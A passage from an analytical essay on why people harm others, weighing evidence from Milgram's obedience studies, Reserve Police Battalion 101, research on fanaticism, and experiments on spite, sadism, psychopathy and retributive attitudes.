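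Their answers may also be unreliable. Someone who has apparently electrocuted a stranger has a strong motive to remember that he saw through the trick, and Kunda's work suggests that he could come to believe it sincerely. Dolan reports that in recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions, most of the obedient participants said they had gone on because they did not think the learner was really being harmed. But men who knew the shocks were fake would have had little reason to tremble, and anyone who was unsure was risking a stranger's life on a guess when he could have got up and looked into the next room.

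### In the service of science

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought his research worthwhile, not really because they were obeying orders. Participants tended to continue when he told them that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. Fewer people continued when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, where science had less prestige. When Milgram later thanked participants for their contribution to science, one replied, "I am happy to have been of service".

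If Haslam and Reicher are right, Milgram's experiment supports the view that people pursue what seems good to them. On their account, the teachers did something terrible because they thought it would help people learn.

Recordings of the sessions are evidence against this. In *'Please continue'*, an article on The Open University's website, the psychologist David Kaposi describes listening to 140 of them. The experimenter used "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other prompts put together, and it almost always worked. He made little attempt to inspire anyone, and when he did argue for going on, people tended to walk out. Kaposi thinks the phrase worked by brushing aside the participant's worries.

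Kaposi and a colleague, David Sumeghy, then checked whether participants had done the memory test properly. As Petrova (2026) explains in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, they divided the procedure for each shock into five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed every step throughout, and they broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their shocks. They often read out the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it, which should have bothered anyone who cared about a study of memory.

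Those who eventually refused broke the rules in only 30.6 per cent of their shocks. Part of this difference may be due to timing, since participants made more mistakes once the learner began to protest, and those who refused left before the end. Participants may also have made mistakes because they panicked, which they could do while still thinking the research important.

Other researchers have tested the idea with real shocks, so there is no doubt about whether participants believe in them. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar ordered people to give mildly painful shocks to another participant. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused as often as the others, and several earlier studies had also found no link. But mild shocks may not create enough conflict for people to need a noble cause. The best reading of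 Milgram's results is probably that most people find it hard to break off a procedure they have agreed to, and that a cause helps some of them feel better about continuing.

Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is poor evidence about what ordinary people do when given power, because he coached the guards. He assigned students at random to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and ended the experiment after six days because the guards had become abusive. He attributed the abuse to the uniform and the role, and the experiment once seemed to show that people need no orders to be cruel. But Zimbardo had told the guards beforehand that they could make the prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, notes that the coaching also covered blindfolds and strip searches, and that the published account left most of it out. In a similar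 study that Haslam and Reicher ran with the BBC, nobody coached the guards, and the prisoners successfully challenged their authority.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, examines people who killed for more than a year, whereas laboratory participants can go home after an hour. Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of nearly 500 men from Hamburg, mostly middle-aged and working-class, who were old enough to have grown up before the Nazis came to power. Browning relied mainly on the statements that 210 of them gave to West German investigators in the 1960s and early 1970s.

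On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 outside the Polish village of Józefów. Visibly upset, he told them to round up the village's Jews, pick out the men who could work, and shoot the women, children and old people. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Others asked for different duties once the shooting had begun, or slipped away, but the historian Christopher Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those assigned to shoot kept shooting until they had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

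Fear of punishment cannot explain why the men took part in the killing. Trapp protected those who stepped out, and Browning notes that in decades of trials no defendant could document a case in which the Nazis had severely punished a German for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning gives most weight to conformity. A man who refused left his comrades to do more of a horrible job and looked like a coward. Those who refused mostly said they were too weak, rather than that the killing was wrong, so they did not reproach the others. Careers mattered too, since some of those who refused said they had businesses to go back to and did not need promotion.

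Over time the battalion divided. Some men became eager killers and volunteered for hunts in the forests. The largest group shot when told to but did not look for opportunities to kill. A minority, which Browning puts at under a fifth, found ways to avoid killing. One policeman at Józefów said he had shot only children, because his neighbour was shooting their mothers and he told himself the children could not live without them. He may have believed this at the time, and he may also have told himself this to make an unbearable act look like mercy.

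Daniel Goldhagen read much of the same testimony and reached a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that most Germans of the time held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the policemen killed Jews because they thought Jews deserved to die. He pointed out that some of them beat and mocked their victims without orders before shooting them, and took photographs as souvenirs. He rejected perpetrators' statements excusing themselves unless other evidence supported them.

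Browning objected that this rule removes most of the testimony that could count against Goldhagen. He added that Germans had also killed large numbers of Soviet prisoners, Poles and disabled Germans. He also pointed out that the battalion included a group of men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany and who, on the little evidence available, seem to have behaved much like the rest. Still, the unordered cruelty shows that some men wanted to hurt Jews, although it does not show how many. Conformity cannot fully explain the cruelty either, because, as with Augustine and the pears, it leaves out why the comrades approved. Browning himself thinks that years of propaganda had left the policemen feeling no obligation to Jews.

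### Violence as a duty

The killers Goldhagen describes think they are doing right. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is committed by people who feel morally permitted or even obliged to commit it, though they do not claim that the violence is right. On their account, people hurt others to create, protect or repair four kinds of relationship, based on unity, rank, equality and proportion. A father who kills his daughter to restore his family's honour is protecting its unity, a parent who beats a child for disrespect is enforcing rank, and a gang that kills one man for each of its dead is enforcing equality.

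In 2017 Rai and two colleagues tested one consequence of the theory. They found that describing victims in dehumanising terms made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not for moral reasons. This makes sense, since there is no point in punishing a creature that cannot understand what it did. It also casts doubt on the common belief that killers must first stop seeing their victims as human. However, the participants were only judging imagined cases, and the book relies mostly on history and ethnography, which can show that a motive is common but not that it lies behind most violence.

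The psychologist Roy Baumeister gives moral conviction a smaller role. In *Evil* (1997) he lists four roots of violence and cruelty: using force to get something, reacting to a blow to one's pride, serving an ideal, and enjoying hurting others. He thinks that sadists are a small minority. He also thinks that victims see malice where there is none, because they lose much more than the perpetrator gains. A mugger who spends the $20 in an afternoon may leave his victim afraid to go out for a year.

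Milgram's participants do not fit easily under any of Baumeister's four headings. They had nothing to gain, nobody had insulted them, and few seemed to enjoy themselves. The list describes people who start violence better than people who go along with it.

### Reasons and excuses

The chief objection to both books is that perpetrators' reasons may be excuses. Some of the evidence comes from Baumeister's own work. In 1990 he and two colleagues asked people to write about a time when someone had made them angry and a time when they had made someone else angry. People described what was done to them as senseless and the harm as lasting, but described what they had done as an isolated incident with understandable causes. If people play down their part in a quarrel, we can expect them to play down their part in a murder too.

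The excuses perpetrators give depend on who is listening, and in court they plead obedience. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of millions of Jews to their deaths, said at his trial in 1961 that he had only followed orders. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, took him for a diligent bureaucrat. But Haslam and Reicher cite historians who found that he had taken pride in his work and defied his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler too lenient. Before his capture, Eichmann had told sympathisers in Argentina that he regretted not killing more Jews. He may have been boasting to this audience, but his conduct during the war supports what he said.

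People who take part in cruelty out of greed can pass for idealists among their comrades. Himmler told SS generals in 1943 that they had a moral right to kill the Jews, but no right to take so much as a cigarette from them. Many of the killers robbed their victims anyway. A man who believed in the cause and also robbed his victims may have killed for either reason or both.

Emilie Caspar, Le's co-author, has interviewed people who took part in the killings in Rwanda and Cambodia, and thinks we should believe those who say they followed orders. According to Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, she also cites brain scans that show different patterns when participants give shocks under orders than when they choose freely. The scans are some evidence that acting under orders feels different, but they don't show that a particular killer had no reasons of his own. A killer who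 still lives beside his victims' families also has a strong motive to deny having such reasons.

### Fanaticism

Even if many killers were conformists, somebody had to decide on the killing. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors argue that fanatics usually made that decision. They define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They examined 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and judged that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst, including the Taiping Rebellion and the crimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions were the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which was driven mainly by greed. Althaus and his co-authors attribute 69 per cent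 of all the deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones.

Some critics say that the danger lies less in zealotry than in confident, respectable ideas that nobody questions. They cite Indonesia, where between 500,000 and a million people died in anti-communist massacres in 1965–66, with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to defend freedom. The essay's defenders answer that this was fanatical anti-communism. That may be true, but if killing on a vast scale for a cause is enough to make a government fanatical, the high percentage follows partly from the definition. Others complain that the count leaves out accidental famines and so gives too much weight to ideological killers. The essay excludes these famines deliberately because it is about what people intend.

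The figures also describe movements and regimes, not the people in them. Althaus and his co-authors accept that some followers merely conform and others are cynical opportunists, as Browning found in a single battalion. So their estimate may be right about who starts atrocities and still be weak evidence of the motives of those who carry them out.

### Where the four positions fit

Few of these cases fit only one of the four positions about human motives.

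| Who | Position it supports best | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram's participants who trembled and went on | People care about the good but rank it below other things | They thought the research was worth it |
| Policemen who shot when told but never volunteered | People care about the good but rank it below other things | They cared only about their own standing |
| Men who killed for profit in the Congo | Everyone pursues their own interest | They cared about the victims, but less than about the money |
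| Eichmann | Everyone pursues what seems good to them | He hated Jews and used the ideology to justify it |
| Policemen who tormented victims before shooting them | Some people want evil for its own sake | They thought of the torment as deserved punishment |

Fanatics are the most convincing examples for the guise of the good thesis, and the least comforting, because someone can sincerely aim at the good and reliably bring about the worse outcome. They are also hard for egoists to explain. A suicide bomber gives up everything he could enjoy in this life, so egoists have to suppose that he is counting on paradise or posthumous glory. That may be true of some, but it is less plausible for the atheists who have died for a revolution.

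The tormentors are the hardest to classify, because hatred and a belief in punishment usually come together. Some of the people Althaus and his co-authors surveyed wanted evildoers to suffer for ever, which they see as justice and almost everyone else sees as malice. One way to tell the two motives apart would be to see how a tormentor reacts when he learns that his victim is innocent. If he was punishing the victim, he should stop and feel some horror, so carrying on would show that he wanted the suffering.

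## How many people want others to suffer

A policeman who torments a prisoner may enjoy the man's pain, hate him or think he deserves it. Another policeman may feel nothing and shoot because it is his turn. Psychologists and economists have looked for each of these motives in ordinary people, in situations where far less is at stake. The shopper who saw a stranger drop $30 could have any of these motives.

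| Motive | What the shopper wants | News that would disappoint her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The $30, whatever happens to him | The notes are fake |
| Spite | For him to have less, even if she has to drop the notes down a drain | A friend has replaced his money |
| Sadism | To watch him search his pockets | He never noticed the loss |
| Retribution | For him to suffer because she saw him cheat a cashier | Another man cheated the cashier |

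The indifferent shopper gives the stranger's loss no weight, so she will harm him for a small gain and help him for an equally small one. The spiteful shopper gives his money a negative weight, so she prefers the worse outcome for him even when the better one would cost her nothing. She doesn't need him to suffer, and would be satisfied if he lost money but was too rich to care. A sadist would not be satisfied by a loss that nobody felt. The shopper who wants retribution thinks the world is better if a guilty man suffers. If she is wrong, she fails to prefer the good because she is mistaken about what it is. Augustine suspected that he had wanted evil because it was evil, but none of these shoppers has to.

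### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is the extreme form of indifference. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which scores people from 0 to 40 on traits such as callousness, lack of remorse and impulsiveness. If psychopaths couldn't tell right from wrong, they would be more like people who can't see colours than people who prefer evil.

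In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this with a distinction that small children can make. They say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair described acts of both sorts to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure hospitals in Britain. The psychopaths didn't distinguish between the two sorts, and surprisingly said that breaking ordinary rules would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they didn't grasp the difference and were condemning everything to show how well they had learned the rules.

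In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many would be wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick those out. Because they knew the number, prisoners couldn't impress anyone by condemning the whole list. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well prisoners did, but intelligence and some component traits of psychopathy did. In a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues, psychopathic offenders also judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

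These tests show that psychopaths know what other people call wrong. They may still use "wrong" only in R. M. Hare's inverted-commas sense, as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids. But if someone knows that her act will hurt another person and that everyone condemns it, and she does it without a qualm, she is indifferent, and any ignorance she has doesn't excuse her.

In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled surveys of the general adult population and estimated that 4.5 per cent were psychopaths. Among studies that used Hare's checklist, the figure was 1.2 per cent. The lower figure is more reliable, because a trained interviewer scores the checklist, using records where possible, while most of the other studies relied on what people said about themselves. Milder indifference is far more common. More than a third of the players in ordinary dictator games gave the stranger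 nothing.

### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

The economist Klaus Abbink and his colleagues devised a way to measure spite with money. Two strangers receive equal amounts, and each decides whether to destroy some of the other's money without knowing what the other will do. Neither can profit from doing so. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) introduced a version in which the destroyer also has to pay.

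Ibanez, Saadaoui and Georgantzis ran this game with 172 people in Montpellier (*An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, 2022). Each player had 100 units, worth €15, and could pay 10 of them to destroy 50 of their partner's. The instructions described this as "reducing" the other person's money, never as destroying it. Eighteen people, or 10.5 per cent, paid to reduce their partner's money.

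The weights from the dictator game show how much ill will this takes. If a player values each unit of her partner's money at *w* units of her own, doing nothing is worth 100 + 100*w* to her, and destroying is worth 90 + 50*w*. Destroying is better only when *w* is below minus 0.2, which means she would give up more than 20 cents to make her partner lose a euro.

She might instead want to come out ahead. If her partner leaves her money alone, destroying his puts her 40 units ahead, with 90 to his 50, instead of level with him. If he destroys hers, destroying his leaves them level at 40 each, instead of leaving her 40 behind. Either way, she pays 10 units to improve her position relative to his by 40. Someone who cared only about rank could make that choice without caring whether he was upset.

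Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, doubt that rank explains much, because most people dislike being ahead as well as being behind. But only one person in ten destroyed anything in Montpellier, and that minority may well be the people who enjoy being ahead.

Players may also destroy because they expect their partners to. Both decide at once, so this can't protect them, and they are taking revenge for something that may never happen. In Montpellier, players expected about 23 per cent of the others to destroy, more than twice as many as did. A player's own chance of destroying rose by about five percentage points for each additional person in ten whom she expected to destroy. Ibanez and colleagues take this as evidence of retaliation in advance, but it could also be that people who mean harm assume that others do too.

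Players who scored higher on a questionnaire about manipulating people were also more likely to destroy, whatever they expected their partners to do. Expectations therefore don't explain all of the destruction, but after allowing for them, the share of players acting out of plain ill will is probably below 10 per cent.

### When harm is free

Hume thought that anyone with nothing at stake would have at least a cool preference for what helps others. Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, gave 150 American students a choice that closely tests this claim. Each student could take $2 and let a stranger have $2, or take $2 and let the stranger have $1. As Hume would expect, 86 per cent chose the equal split. The other 14 per cent left the stranger with a dollar less, though they got no more money themselves.

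The result changed when the stranger could end up with more money than the person choosing. Offered $2 each or $2 for themselves and $4 for the stranger, 42 per cent chose $2 each. When they could have $3 and the stranger $5, 31 per cent still chose $2 each, giving up a dollar to stop the stranger getting three more. This looks like envy or a strong attachment to equality, and Corgnet and colleagues call people spiteful only if they lower the other person's payment both when they are ahead and when they are behind. They also found that students who did badly on trick questions, which catch people who answer without reflection, were more likely to be spiteful or egalitarian, so some of the 14 per cent may have chosen in haste.

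Players destroy much more when they can do it secretly. In the original game, Abbink and Sadrieh had 40 students at Tilburg University earn money by judging magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings at no charge. Students destroyed something in 8.5 per cent of their decisions when the partner could tell who was responsible, and in 39.4 per cent when each player also suffered a random loss that could conceal the destruction. In both versions, destruction rose sharply in the last round, when partners could no longer retaliate.

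In Abbink and Herrmann's game, more people destroyed money when chance might have destroyed it anyway. Like the dictators who preferred not to know what the stranger would get, they seem to have found it easier to do harm when they had an excuse.

But free destruction is weak evidence of malice. A person with a *w* of exactly zero has no reason either to destroy or to refrain, so she might destroy out of boredom or curiosity. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to limit this by giving students plenty of other work to do. Only charging people to destroy can separate malice from boredom, and when destruction cost money, about one in ten paid for it.

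*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) gives a better idea of whether spite is a lasting trait. In an auction experiment, 48 students at Maastricht University bid for an item in groups of three, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Everyone made an opening bid, then saw the highest one and could raise their own. If the opening bids are 100, 50 and 40 and nobody raises, the winner pays 50. If the lowest bidder goes up to 99, she still loses and pays nothing, but the winner pays 99. Losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so she had no need to win. The winner never learned whether anyone had pushed up the price on purpose.

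In nearly 70 per cent of the choices where a student was not trying to win, she did either no harm or as much as she could. It made no difference whether the most she could do was small or large. But of the 45 students who had a chance to do harm, only five did the maximum every time and only six never did any. Most students' level of spite stayed steady over the 16 auctions, and ten of the twelve who changed became more spiteful.

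A purely selfish student wouldn't care which losing bid she entered. Kimbrough and Reiss argue that such students would have spread their bids evenly, which didn't happen. But someone who doesn't care may also leave her bid unchanged, or bid as high as she can for fun. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) left auctions of this general type out of their review, *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, because they couldn't find a clear rule for telling spite from ordinary overbidding. The Maastricht design does, however, remove one common reason for overbidding, the hope of winning.

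Their review covers 95 studies and 24,086 participants, who destroyed other people's money on about 30 per cent of the occasions when they could. The rate was 60 per cent in games of repeated theft and counter-theft, but 14 per cent in games where players could punish one another after a group task. People destroyed less when others were watching and, in the two-player games, when they had to pay to do it. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured results that showed more destruction.

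That 30 per cent is close to the third of players in Stanley and colleagues' study who put a negative weight on a stranger's payoff, but it counts occasions rather than people, and includes harm done out of envy, revenge or boredom. A fair estimate is that 5 to 15 per cent of people will make a stranger worse off, for no gain, when the stranger has done nothing and isn't ahead of them. It is among the firmer findings in experimental economics that some people will do this, but the percentage is much less certain, because most of the players were students and small changes in the rules can triple it.

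### Muffin, Ike and Tootsie

Losing €7.50 is hardly suffering, but a 2013 study by Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus looked for people who enjoy causing pain by offering students something cruel to do. In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, 71 people had to pick one of four unpleasant jobs. They could kill bugs themselves, assist the experimenter in killing them, scrub dirty toilets or put up with the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs received live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and dropped them into a converted coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

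Nineteen people chose to kill bugs, 19 to help kill them, 24 to clean toilets and nine to endure ice water. The killers scored highest on a sadism questionnaire, which had items such as "Hurting people is exciting". This held after the researchers allowed for fear of bugs, disgust, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people).

The 27 per cent who chose to kill weren't all sadists. Every alternative was unpleasant, and many people who would never hurt a dog would rather crush a woodlouse than clean a toilet. According to the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* (2013), sadists reported less pleasure than other people in all of the jobs, including the killing, though sadists who killed enjoyed their task more than those who chose another. The researchers suggested that cruelty may make up for sadists' generally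 low mood.

The second experiment is more informative because the apparent victim was a person and students sometimes had to work for the chance to hurt them. Another 71 students thought they were competing in a test of reaction times against someone in the next room. Whenever they won a round, they could blast the opponent with loud noise. The opponent, really a computer program, never did it to them, but students who scored high on sadism blasted it anyway. In some rounds, students first had to do a dull task, crossing out letters in a Latin text, to earn the chance. Only those who scored high on sadism were willing to do it. Those who scored high on psychopathy weren't, as one would expect of people who don't care about a stranger's pain either way.

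A later study reused both tasks, with an actor in a recorded video as the victim of the noise. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* reports that psychopathy best predicted how much people enjoyed doing harm. This supports the idea that some people enjoy harming others, but not the division between sadists who enjoy it and psychopaths who are indifferent. Perhaps many psychopaths like hurting people but won't work for the chance to do it.

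These studies are too small to show how common sadism is, and they compare people's scores without classifying anyone as a sadist. They are compatible with Baumeister's judgment that sadists are a small minority and, at a guess, with any share from 1 to 10 per cent.

### Suffering that people think is deserved

Far more people want the guilty to suffer. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, surveyed about 900 people on whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it does no good to them or to society. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70 per cent answered above 5. But when respondents named the most important aim of punishment in their own words, only 12 per cent mentioned suffering, while 35 per cent mentioned deterrence and 32 per cent rehabilitation. When they ranked five aims, 24 per cent put giving offenders what they deserve first, and 24 per cent put it last.

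The philosopher Michael Moore argues that justice requires wrongdoers to suffer. He asks us to imagine having killed a sleeping girlfriend because she slipped out of our embrace. Moore thinks we would feel "guilty unto death" and that no punishment would seem more than we deserved. If we would judge ourselves this way, he argues, judging others the same way isn't malicious. To exclude other reasons for punishment, he also imagines a rapist who can no longer harm anyone and whose punishment would deter nobody. He expects most of us would still want the rapist punished.

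Bauer and Poama tested this case in an experiment. All participants read about David, a rapist who had become harmless after a head injury and had served ten years in prison. The versions differed in how he felt in prison and in whether he wrote to his victim to apologise and offered to work for an organisation that helps abused women. Participants then rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

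| David in prison | Made no apology | Apologised and offered to help |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Very unhappy | 5.6 | 6.7 |

David's misery made the outcome seem a little more just, and his remorse had about twice the effect. The description of his remorse was longer, which may have increased its influence, and every version included ten years in prison, which many readers may have counted as suffering enough. Still, these readers mostly wanted David to see what he had done. Victor Tadros argues similarly against Moore that a person who recognises her wrong may suffer as a result without thinking that she deserves to suffer. Martha Nussbaum goes further and calls the belief that suffering itself brings about justice a kind of "magical thinking".

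Someone who wants David punished prefers the good if Moore is right, but if Nussbaum is right, she mistakenly wants pointless pain and would stop wanting it if she saw that it was pointless. She isn't a sadist on either view, because her wish depends on his guilt and has a limit, and something other than pain could largely satisfy it. When people want others to suffer without limit, and no repentance could change their minds, it is much harder to believe that they want justice.

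### Building a hell

David Althaus and Clare Harris asked about that kind of suffering in a survey reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. It covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 passed the checks for careful and honest answers. One statement in the survey was that if there were no hell, people ought to build one, so that everyone evil would suffer terribly and without end. Two others were about a system that would make people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

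Many people contradicted themselves, so Althaus and Harris counted only those they call consistent. These people agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said in a separate question that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it didn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
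| We should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

China was at the lower end of the second group, with 16 to 19 per cent depending on the statement, although most Chinese people are not religious.

In one table from the survey, a quarter of Chinese respondents condemned at least 58 per cent of humanity to eternal pain. A reader suspected that many of them had not been paying attention. The table included almost everyone, whether or not they had passed the attention checks. Among those who passed, a quarter condemned at least 10 per cent. The reader replied that so large a drop showed how carelessly many of the Chinese respondents had answered, so even the remaining answers might be unreliable. Pakistan's data are worse, since only 13 per cent of respondents there passed the checks.

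Harris answered, correctly, that random clicking would rarely produce the three answers she required. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, "Forever" was one of eleven durations, and almost any position on the last slider is 1 per cent or more, so about 4 per cent of random clickers would qualify. She added that the share did not fall when she included everyone who had failed the checks. This is not very reassuring, because including random clickers should have pulled the share down towards 4 per cent. The people who failed were probably careless in a more consistent way, for example by reading every question as an invitation to condemn evil people and choosing the harshest answer.

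The wish for a hell is also more than sadism. It had a correlation of only 0.25 with scores on a sadism scale that has no questions about what people deserve, and a stronger one, 0.37, with the belief that society should always uphold one's own principles, whether or not other people agree. Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven will see the damned suffer and will rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not in the pain. Some respondents may have meant something similar. But a finite life of wrongdoing can hardly deserve endless agony, so even respondents who sincerely call it justice want a far worse outcome than justice could require.

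There is therefore good evidence that many people want criminals to suffer even when it brings no further benefit, though the share ranges from an eighth to 70 per cent depending on the question's wording. Between 7 and 25 per cent say that they want endless torment for some people, but this range is unreliable because it comes from unrepresentative online samples and a question that few respondents can have considered before. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want to act on it. Nobody knows how many of the respondents who agreed to build a hell would also not want to do so in reality.
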